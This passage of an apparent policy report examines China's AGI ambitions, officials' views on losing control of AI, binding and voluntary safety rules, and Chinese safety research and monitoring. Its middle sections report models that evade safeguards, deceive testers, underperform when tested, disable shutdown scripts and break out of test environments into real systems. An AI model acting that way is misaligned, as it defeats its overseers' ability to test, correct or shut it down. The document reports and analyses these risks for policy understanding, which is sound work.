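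A year later, Alibaba reported results in a press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), which openly uses the term "recursive self-improvement". According to the release, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max model designed experiments, checked data and diagnosed errors over a month of fully automated work. After 33 cycles, an updated version scored 45 on an Artificial Analysis scale, up from 40. This is real but limited self-improvement. The five-point gain does not show that each cycle made the next one faster or more productive, which a runaway process would also require.

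Alibaba also said it wanted to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Wu told the same conference that machines could one day do 1,000 times as much thinking as people, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). He estimated that they currently do less than 3 percent as much as people. These figures are partly marketing, since Alibaba would sell the AI services that do this thinking.

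### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

Liang Wenfeng has less to gain from such talk, and he has backed his words with more of his own money. In May 2026, DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first outside funding round, and Liang supplied 40 percent of it. A transcript of his four-hour online meeting with investors leaked in July. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* translates some of the questions and answers.

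DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but there are good reasons to accept its main points. A Chinese newspaper said that an institution involved in the investment had verified its record of the meeting (EconoTimes, 2026, *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research*). A month before the leak, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors he was pursuing AGI. Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused another funding round, so he probably did not mean the remarks as publicity.

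Liang told the investors that a DeepSeek model should first be useful to DeepSeek itself, by helping the company build the next model faster. He called this "the fastest route to AGI". He said the obstacle is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, and that nobody had found a method that works. Once models can learn this way, he expects them to develop better models on their own. ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) quotes him as calling this a "gradual singularity" (渐进的奇点). He sees no critical point at which AGI suddenly arrives, although he expects progress to become non-linear as AI speeds up research.

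The company was still far from automating itself in May. Liang said AI was helping his staff but not yet working independently, and that half of the core researchers were labelling data.

His remarks also separate DeepSeek's aims from the state's. "The government won't give me a single cent," he said, explaining why the company had to earn money. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* warns against taking this literally, because the Party can pressure a small laboratory whether or not it funds it. It also notes that the dangers of AGI did not come up in four hours of discussion.

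### Zhipu, Tencent and the rest

Other founders have made similar statements. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said his company researches superintelligence and aims "to lead the world", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* describes AGI-Next, a summit held by Zhipu and Tsinghua University in January 2026, where both men spoke alongside leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent. Tencent's speaker, Yao Shunyu, had come from OpenAI. Robin Li of Baidu, by contrast, has said today's best AI is far from AGI and nobody knows how to get there.

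Martin Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese companies believe in AGI and recursive self-improvement more than most observers think. He cites the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and says other laboratories, which he does not name, have talked on earnings calls about trying to "unleash" self-improvement.

Some companies and laboratories may be automating their research without calling it recursive self-improvement (递归自我改进). MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环) that feeds a system's own experience back into its training, and said that its system had discovered more than 100 new model designs in two days. Neither used the term, and the institute presented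 its work as part of AI+. Qian does not think they were hiding anything. Automating code and experiments saves money whatever a company believes about AGI. Foreign analysts who search Chinese speeches for American terms will therefore miss some of this work.

### AGI through robots

Qian's main finding is that many Chinese researchers expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. American laboratories increasingly put their hopes in AI that writes code and does research, which could improve very fast because all its work happens in a data centre. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, described a longer feedback loop. Developers first build a "brain" that understands language and images and can predict what will happen in the world. They then give it hands and feet, and the model changes itself in response to the results of its actions.

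Several senior scientists see interaction with people or the physical world as part of AI's development. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University describes three stages: language models interact with people, then agents interact with the virtual world, then robots interact with the physical world. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts physical interaction last. Andrew Yao considers robots essential if AI is to understand the physical world, though he expects large models to remain the foundation. Zhu Songchun wants machines to acquire values by living among people.

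The idea has reached the top of the Party. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 at a meeting chaired by Xi, thinks of AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. The Five-Year Plan's sentence on AGI also begins by listing multimodal, agentic, embodied and swarm intelligence, which are much the same components the scientists had been discussing.

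Qian points out that China's position gives its researchers a reason to prefer this route. A theory in which robots matter most suits a country with many factories and too few chips, just as the American theory suits a country with many chips and too few factories. Professional interests could strengthen the preference, as Zhang Bo has worked on embodied AI since the 1980s. The government probably funds robots because the workforce is shrinking. Local governments have paid for "boot camps" where hundreds of robots practise ordinary tasks, which would make sense even without any interest in AGI.

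Qian's finding describes senior academics and state laboratories well, but it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek and Alibaba, the companies nearest the frontier, will do next. Liang told investors that models of the physical world had little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. He expects AI to end up in robots only after it has learned to improve itself, which reverses Zhang Bo's order. Wu still speaks of data from the physical world, but the 33 cycles that Alibaba reported in 2026 took place entirely in software.

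### Budgets, chips and secrecy

Statements of intent are cheap, so it helps to ask what China would do differently under each explanation.

| | The state is racing to AGI | Companies pursue AGI, the state wants wide use | AGI is mostly a slogan | Evidence up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Huge central funding for a few laboratories | Private money for frontier models, state money for many industries | Money for products that sell now | DeepSeek raised private money; state funds cover many technologies |
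| Compute | Chips pooled in giant clusters | Companies gather what they can | Most chips serve customers | Scattered clusters, and frontier training on rented chips abroad |
| Secrecy | Closed models, hidden sites | Open models with some state controls | Publicity | Open models, some travel limits, registration of exports |

The budgets fit the middle explanation best. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised AI companies a trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but the money was also for chips, robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. Four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, about six times what Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent may spend on capital projects. Still, Liang put some 20 billion yuan of his own money into a company that he says has only one main goal, and he would have little reason to do that if the goal were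 just a slogan.

Low spending could simply mean that China cannot buy enough chips. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they could. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, and spread them over many small sites. In May 2026 Liang made a related complaint that far too many Chinese companies were building foundation models and that this wasted resources.

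The choices Beijing was free to make are more revealing than the totals. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the first to build it would win, would be unlikely to have left Nvidia's H200 chips stuck in Hong Kong. Beijing's decision makes more sense if it expects a long contest in which a domestic chip industry matters more than a few months of progress. Huawei reportedly allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest chips, which is fewer than the big internet companies got and only about 1 percent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. If the state were directing chips towards AGI, DeepSeek should have had priority.

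Evidence on secrecy is more mixed. Laboratory leaders told Asia Society's researchers in July 2026 that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and the export rules proposed in October would still let companies publish them. The leaders also said that frontier training relied largely on advanced foreign chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. Washington can cut off that access, so it would be strange for a secret national project to depend on it. But the authorities have restricted the travel of some AI researchers, which suggests that they regard the researchers' knowledge as valuable.

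None of this rules out a hidden programme. Estimates of China's total computing power differ by millions of chips, so a secret cluster of 100,000 could fit within the margin of error. But the programme would also need skilled researchers, and somebody would probably notice if they disappeared from ordinary companies. In 2025, ChinaTalk suggested watching for the government or big investors to pool resources while changing their public tone. The tone has changed somewhat since then, with the sentence in the Five-Year Plan, but the resources remain dispersed.

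### Would the first to superintelligence win?

The dispute over China's aims matters most to people who think the first country to build superintelligence will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead that no rival could reverse. According to Sheehan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds a strong version of this view, in which China could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient if it builds superintelligence first.

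For that to happen, the leader's advantage would have to grow, most likely because its AI was improving itself faster than anyone else's. The leader would then have to turn better software into weapons or attacks that disabled an opponent's defences, before the opponent caught up, stole the technology or retaliated.

Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would lead to military victory, and he says nuclear specialists share his doubts. A country that attacked another's nuclear forces would have to disable nearly all of them at once, and smarter software does not remove the risk of missing a few. Nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, as Bessent's side could point out, but that uncertainty is a weak basis for confidence that the attack would work.

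The first step is more open to question. Qian describes a common American view that the first laboratory to start recursive self-improvement wins, because its software gains would compound until no Chinese laboratory could match it. If so, a lag of a few months could become permanent. Liang expects non-linear progress without a critical point, which is compatible with a growing American lead but gives less support to the idea that a single moment decides the contest. If Zhang Bo is right that general intelligence needs long experience of the physical world, a lead in software would compound more slowly and rivals would have time to respond.

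Chinese laboratories show little sign of sharing the American view. Chorzempa says that they see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and then build on the solutions. That strategy makes sense only if they expect to survive coming second. The government has also sounded unhurried, at least in public. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said that China will not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition", although a government that was racing might well say the same.

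Beijing could change its position on AGI. In December 2025, the American policy analyst Dean Ball was relieved that China did not seem "AGI-pilled", or convinced of AGI's importance. He worried about what would happen if that changed, because a country that starts late has to spend more to catch up.

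## How seriously do Chinese officials take the risk of losing control of AI?

Chinese officials have described the risk of losing control of AI in stronger terms every year since 2024, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping told an international audience that AI must stay under human control. But officials have done much less to make companies prepare for that risk. China's binding AI rules still deal mainly with forbidden content and ordinary security failures.

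The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, makes this concern harder to measure because officials may use it for two different problems. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It can mean that a machine stops following its rules, as when a delivery robot drives into a wall, or that people can no longer direct it, as when an AI system copies itself onto other computers.

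### Three frameworks in three years

The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued its first safety framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The committee was writing partly for foreign readers from the start, since it presented the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and researchers.

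| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control | AI might do such things after a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence | AI already shows self-accelerating improvement, which might outrun human foresight and control |
| Guiding principle | None on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | Same principle, with misbehaving agents named as a prominent risk |
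| Main groups of risk | Flaws in the technology; risks in its use | Adds wider effects, for example on jobs and ethics | Adds separate headings for agents and robots |

*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, is the source for the wording on loss of control in the first two versions of TC260's framework. In 2024 TC260 said only that it could not rule out a future in which AI escapes human control. A year later, an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

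In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 shifted from describing a possible future to describing the present. It wrote that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend of recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升). TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of AI's progress will exceed what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance. The Chinese wording is less ambiguous than that of many official texts on AGI, because it describes models improving themselves and the process speeding up.

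TC260 also lists deceptive behaviour among the flaws of today's models. A model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately did worse once they detected that they were being tested. In one reported case, a model broke out of its test environment and into a real outside system to get a better score.

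TC260 does not name the models. The last example resembles what happened in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Chinese models can do similar things. Reuters reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got out of a British government test environment in August.

These passages are specific enough to be useful to an engineer. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust the results of safety tests. It also admits that users can remove the safety mechanisms of open-weight models, which Chinese companies are known for. TC260 probably would not have included this if it only wanted to advertise Chinese AI.

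### From false answers to missing chips

Deceptive models are one entry in TC260's very long list of risks. The section on flaws in the technology starts with "hallucinations", or false answers, then moves on to biased algorithms and badly labelled training data. It ends with the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off chips, software, tools and services. Later entries include robots that injure people and agents that start a cyberattack while carrying out an ordinary task. TC260 lists escape from human control among AI's wider effects on society, along with damage to the environment and to culture.

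The list does not show which of these dangers worries officials most, so readers can't infer from it that TC260 considers loss of control more important than bad data. It includes both a model that hides its abilities from testers and an American ban on chip sales, which have little in common except that either could disrupt Chinese AI. The committee does want users of the framework to grade risks by the setting, the system's intelligence and the scale of its use.

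TC260 still calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), but it also gives development and safety equal weight and describes preventing safety risks as the starting point and goal of its work. It promises to take "timely measures" against threats to human survival, though it lists threats to the public's rights, the public interest and national security first. On catastrophic risks, it promises to study standards that everyone could accept. "Study", like "explore", is a weak verb in Chinese policy.

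Foreign readers can easily overrate the framework's authority. The editor's note to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes it to "the Chinese government", but a standards committee, TC260, issued it. 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the CAC's social media account, says that TC260 worked under the CAC's guidance and that one of the CAC's technical centres helped draft the framework. The framework is therefore good evidence of what the CAC, the main AI regulator, thinks.

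Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview transcribed in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a standard for measuring companies. A company that ignored it would not break any rule but might have more trouble at its next inspection.

### What Xi said, and who repeated it

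Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC in July 2026 carries more authority than any framework. He called for close attention to the risks that arise within AI and from its use, and said AI should "always remain under human control". He also posed questions that officials now call the "questions of the times". *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (People's Daily, 2026) quotes three of them: how people should live with machines that have begun to think, how to ensure safety when algorithms help make decisions, and how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics.

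The speech quickly influenced lower-ranking texts. In September TC260 presented its framework as an attempt to answer Xi's questions. The framework's clause on laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control also appears almost word for word in the November essay in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. Both texts probably copied it from Xi's speech, since it ends with the phrase Reuters quotes from the speech. Researchers who treat each repetition as a new sign of concern will count the same sentence several times. The passages that officials did not copy, such as TC260's examples of deceptive models, are better evidence of their own views.

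Xi had used some of the same language before the conference, when he told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He was speaking to China's own leaders, so he had less reason to choose words that would please foreigners.

Chinese scholars have discussed Xi's questions fairly freely. Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, wrote in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026) that AI already reasons better than the best human brains. He thinks people will not choose to obey it, but asks how they can keep using a tool smarter than they are. He thinks AI still lacks intuition, morality and feeling, but leaves open whether it always will. He also expects AI to learn deceit and hatred from human society, so he thinks relations with it will be "complex and dangerous" until people treat one another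 better.

### A security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released its new framework. It appeared in the CAC's own journal, so the same regulator was promoting both. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a Chinese summary, gives his six risks in order:

1. Hostile forces use fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours.
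2. AI makes cyberattacks faster and cheaper.
3. Foreign spies collect more data, and Chinese users leak it through foreign AI products.
4. Countries with an early lead restrict other countries' access to technology.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility disrupt social order.
6. AI changes how armies fight.

Loss of control is not one of the six headings in Chen's essay. He comes closest to it under the fifth, where he worries that nobody may be responsible for a decision that a system makes automatically. He also mentions that someone else could take over an agent's control of a user's device, but that danger comes from a person. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes that Chen's essay does not mention human extinction. She thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear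 society apart.

Chen treated American models as dangerous. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) quotes him calling Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Caixin connects the essay to the 15th Five-Year Plan's programme for modernising the national security system. The risks he chose fit his job, since his ministry deals with spies and political unrest. An industry minister would probably have listed different ones, so the essay is better evidence of one powerful ministry's priorities than of the government's.

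Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, had ranked the dangers differently. Wang listed five risks at a press conference, according to 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The second was an "extreme" risk of loss of control (极端失控风险), which Wang said a leap in models' abilities had revealed. Wang cited recent cases in which agents escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. The fifth was foreign "technological hegemony", which Wang said included export controls and test reports that smear other countries' models.

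### The Qiushi essay

The strongest official language on extinction appeared on 16 November in the Communist Party journal Qiushi. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance", 2026), an author signing as Qing Yuan (青原) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*), AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could even threaten human survival.

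Two earlier passages suggest that the phrase means an "intelligence explosion" here, not just a burst of progress. Qing Yuan writes that AI can improve by repeatedly revising itself, and that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution" (自我进化). Qing Yuan does not claim that each improvement makes the next one faster, which is part of the English term's technical meaning.

Qing Yuan's warning about the danger to human survival takes up one sentence of a long essay on international governance. The essay first raises fake recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The proposed remedies are mild for a danger on that scale. Qing Yuan wants red lines and human control of AI, but also wants room for industry to experiment and does not want a single model of regulation for every country. The essay recommends that countries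 begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Joint work on the danger to human survival would presumably come later.

jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, collects reactions to the essay. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and jacquesthibs notes that it does not call for slowing down. On 27 November, Qiushi's website published the part containing the warning again as a separate article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). The editors were evidently comfortable with it, though they reprinted the other global challenges too and did not single out the sentence on survival.

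| Statement, 2026 | Speaker's position | Position on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Xi at WAIC, July | Head of Party and state | AI must always remain under human control |
| Wang Lihong, 1 September | Deputy head of a CAC bureau | An "extreme" risk has appeared |
| Chen Yixin, 13 September | Minister of state security | Not among his six risks |
| TC260 framework, 14 September | Standards committee guided by the CAC | Models already deceive testers and resist shutdown |
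| Qing Yuan, 16 November | Author in Qiushi, with no post given | AI could threaten human survival |

The most alarming statements come from the people and bodies with the least power to give orders. Xi committed China to a general principle that almost any government could accept, while the warning about human survival came from a Qiushi essay whose author had no stated official post. Qiushi's editors probably would not have printed it if they thought the leadership objected. The essay is therefore good evidence that officials are now allowed to discuss extinction openly, but weak evidence that anyone has told a ministry to act on the risk.

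Even this is a change from a year earlier. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned of threats to human survival and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous experiments. AI Safety in China noted at the time that official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

### CAICT's medium-to-low priority

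CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, ranked AI risks unusually explicitly in a report on 24 November 2025. It judged each risk by its potential harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Serious dangers that were likely and already visible in current systems came first. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries, which were likely but less harmful, were a medium priority. Loss of control and self-awareness in AGI were a "medium-low" priority. CAICT thought the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term, and it wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

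Officials could accept that ranking and still be seriously concerned, since they can fear an accident but deal with likelier ones first. The ranking also predates the 2026 incidents in which models broke into real systems. Two of CAICT's three criteria, likelihood and maturity, depend on what models can do, so the same method could rank the risk higher after those incidents. CAICT's own tests show that it considered the security of coding models pressing in 2025. It examined 15 Chinese models, rated two as high risk, and found that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.

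According to ChinAI, CAICT's April 2024 safety benchmark covered models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". An update a year later reported only on hallucinations. CAICT may have continued the other tests without publishing them, but its published work moved towards faults that customers were already complaining about or could easily notice.

A method that weighs likelihood so heavily has Chinese critics. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, argued in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) that existing work on AI safety pays too little attention to future consequences. Using the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a model, Weng proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. A planner who ranked dangers mainly by likelihood might not have prepared for an accident as rare as Chernobyl. Weng does not speak for the school,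 but the argument was evidently acceptable there.

### What companies must actually do

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules that could help prevent an AI catastrophe, which it defines as an event that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. The measures that deal most directly with such events are mostly voluntary.

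| Measure | Force | Relevance to severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding | Providers of services that could sway public opinion must register them and pass a security assessment |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law, in force January 2026 | Binding | Adds AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight |
| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Government plan | Lists AI *anquan* incidents among dangers to monitor and prevent |
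| Basic security standard for generative AI, April 2025 | Recommended | Sets tests for 31 risks, from content to reliability |
| TC260 emergency guide, September 2025 | Guidance | Sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| TC260 framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Describes deception, resistance to shutdown and self-improvement |

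The revised Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of these. 未来网's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026), a state-media commentary, says the law's new Article 20 wrote the national AI strategy into law for the first time, and praises a clause on using AI to control the risks of AI. Article 20 gives the state a general task but does not require developers to run any test. California's SB 53, which took effect on the same day as the revised law, is narrower but more demanding. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including models that evade their control.

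The guidelines on agents, which the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026, deal most directly with AI that acts on its own. In them, the agencies tell developers to improve their ability to find and stop improper behaviour, and they give users the final say over an agent's decisions. They also list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside poisoned data and software flaws. Given the other risks listed, the phrase probably refers more often to an agent that deletes the wrong files than to one that tries to escape. But a developer that can reliably stop a malfunctioning agent is also better prepared to deal with a deceptive one.

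Emergency planning is similarly ambiguous. The 2025 national plan lists AI *anquan* incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. But *anquan* means both safety and security, so the planners may have been thinking of a large cyberattack or a panic caused by fake news. TC260's more detailed guide divides an emergency into preparation, early warning, response and recovery, the same stages that Chinese law uses for floods and epidemics, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

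The binding rules also apply too late for some of the dangers TC260 describes. The 2023 rules exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public in China, but a model can break out of a laboratory's test environment before it is released. The ethics rules of April 2026 apply before projects start, but they rely on committees inside the universities and companies themselves. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, and that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

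Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers of frontier models state in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger extra safeguards, and what those safeguards would be. They think these requirements would fit easily into China's existing stages of emergency management. China already requires assessments before release and tells companies to report incidents, so regulators could extend those procedures.

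Chinese law also does not clearly give the central government the power to halt a dangerous AI project. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of particular high-risk technologies under strict conditions. He cites warnings from leading scientists that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. In practice, Chinese regulators rarely need such explicit authority, as their crackdown on technology companies after 2020 showed. The lack of a duty to test matters more, because officials cannot stop a dangerous model they have not been told about.

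### Fear, control or diplomacy

Some of this language could be restating an old concern with regime security. Chen's essay supports that view by putting political rumours first, as do the binding rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Officials who talk about keeping AI "under control" may also want more control over the people who use it. But a concern with regime security does not explain why TC260 wrote about models that disable their shutdown scripts. The CAC already has ample authority to censor chatbots, and a model that pretends to be less capable in a test has nothing to do with forbidden content.

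Diplomacy explains more of the official warnings about AI. TC260's 2026 framework includes a full English translation and recommends cooperating through WAICO, China's new international organisation. The Qiushi essay came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Its author blames poor cooperation partly on countries that impose export controls, so the warning about human survival also supports a case against American policy. Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns Over Technology Risks* (2026) describes Beijing responding to warnings about AI in September by calling for governance led by the United Nations.

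The effort has won China some goodwill. In 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), Nicolas Miailhe, who runs the organisation AI Safety Connect, called framework 3.0 a positive direction but said it needs to go deeper. He added that many countries know too little about Chinese work on AI governance. He was speaking to a Chinese outlet after a forum in China, so his praise was probably a little warmer than it would have been elsewhere.

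Chinese officials and advisers also discussed AI risks with domestic audiences, so their statements weren't all meant for foreigners. Xi raised monitoring and emergency response with the Politburo more than a year before his speech in Shanghai. Wang Lihong spoke at the launch of a domestic cybersecurity campaign, and CAICT was advising Chinese regulators and companies when it called the potential harm from loss of control very severe. The regulators also updated their description of the danger as new evidence appeared, which suggests that they weren't mentioning it only for effect. In 2024 they described a hypothetical AI that seeks power, and by 2026 they were describing models that had already lied to testers.

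The concern is therefore probably real, at least among the regulators and experts who write about AI safety, and Xi has given them permission to voice it. So far, the government has given up little to address it. Officials have asked companies to watch for warning signs and prepare for emergencies while they continue to build stronger models, which roughly matches the medium-to-low priority CAICT gave the risk.

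## What do Chinese developers and scientists do about safety?

Chinese AI companies publish safety test results for very few of their models, so outsiders must judge their safety work mostly from research papers, independent tests and written promises. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety test results for 3.6% of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). By the same counts, another 13 releases had some safety disclosure but no result for a specific model.

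| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no such result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The 813 releases without disclosure may still have been tested. The government probably has results for many of them from the CAC's compulsory security assessments, but passing them may not show whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Companies can also test for such dangers and keep the results private.

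The percentage gives a small variant the same weight as a flagship model. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score 10 percent. The review also goes back to 2021, when few models could do serious harm. Counting only each company's strongest recent models would better measure how it handles severe risks.

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its figures can't be used to measure how far they trail American ones. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, judges companies from both countries on the same measures. By December 2025, China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Elon Musk's American company xAI had both shared more about how they assess risk, joining Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The reviewers still thought that companies tested for too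 narrow a range of dangers and that outside reviews were far from independent.

People Asia Society spoke to at WAIC in 2026 said that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. That may be changing at some companies. Concordia AI reported in the autumn that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Moonshot AI also weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights.

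### More papers, little independent money

University scientists produce much of China's published safety research. Concordia AI's 2026 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The Concordia report identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. The 2024 edition found 11 key groups and an average of nearly 15 papers a month.

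These totals depend on what counts as frontier safety. In 2024 the category covered technical work such as making a language model forget dangerous knowledge, studying misuse in biology and chemistry, and testing whether models seek power. A paper on false answers could be included or excluded, and a slightly broader definition would raise the total. The two recent figures also each cover a single month, and monthly counts can vary with conference deadlines. Growth from 15 papers to 57 is probably too large for deadlines alone to explain, but the exact rate is uncertain.

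Researchers outside universities and companies have few ways to pay for their work. Nick Corvino, writing in ChinaTalk in October 2026, said they had "basically no money". EconoTimes cites an estimate that Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but nobody knows how much went to AI safety. Foreign charities cannot easily fund these researchers either, because Chinese law requires such charities to register an office or work through a Chinese partner. Money for temporary projects has to pass through the partner's bank account.

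Corvino argues that these conditions favour established institutions and leave commercial safety organisations dependent on paying customers. The customers most likely to need a safety test are the companies that build the models.

### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia AI runs what it calls China's first third-party platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models. It tests models from several countries with benchmarks and deliberate attacks, and gives each model a Risk Index in four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that the highest index reached so far had risen over a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control.

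This kind of record can only rise or stay level. The increases mean that a new model in each area was riskier than any before it, which could happen even if most other models had become safer.

The results for model families are more useful for comparing countries. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas, while the indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell in some areas. GPT and Claude models were among the most capable in the world, so the index must give considerable weight to safeguards as well as dangerous abilities.

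Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that loss-of-control safety had stagnated. Safeguards against misuse were improving over the same period. One likely reason for the difference is that companies find it easier to train a model to refuse a request for a weapon than to ensure it never resists shutdown. A refusal is also easier for regulators and customers to notice.

By August, Concordia AI had reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so changes to the tests may explain some of the rise.

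### DeepSeek commissions an outside test

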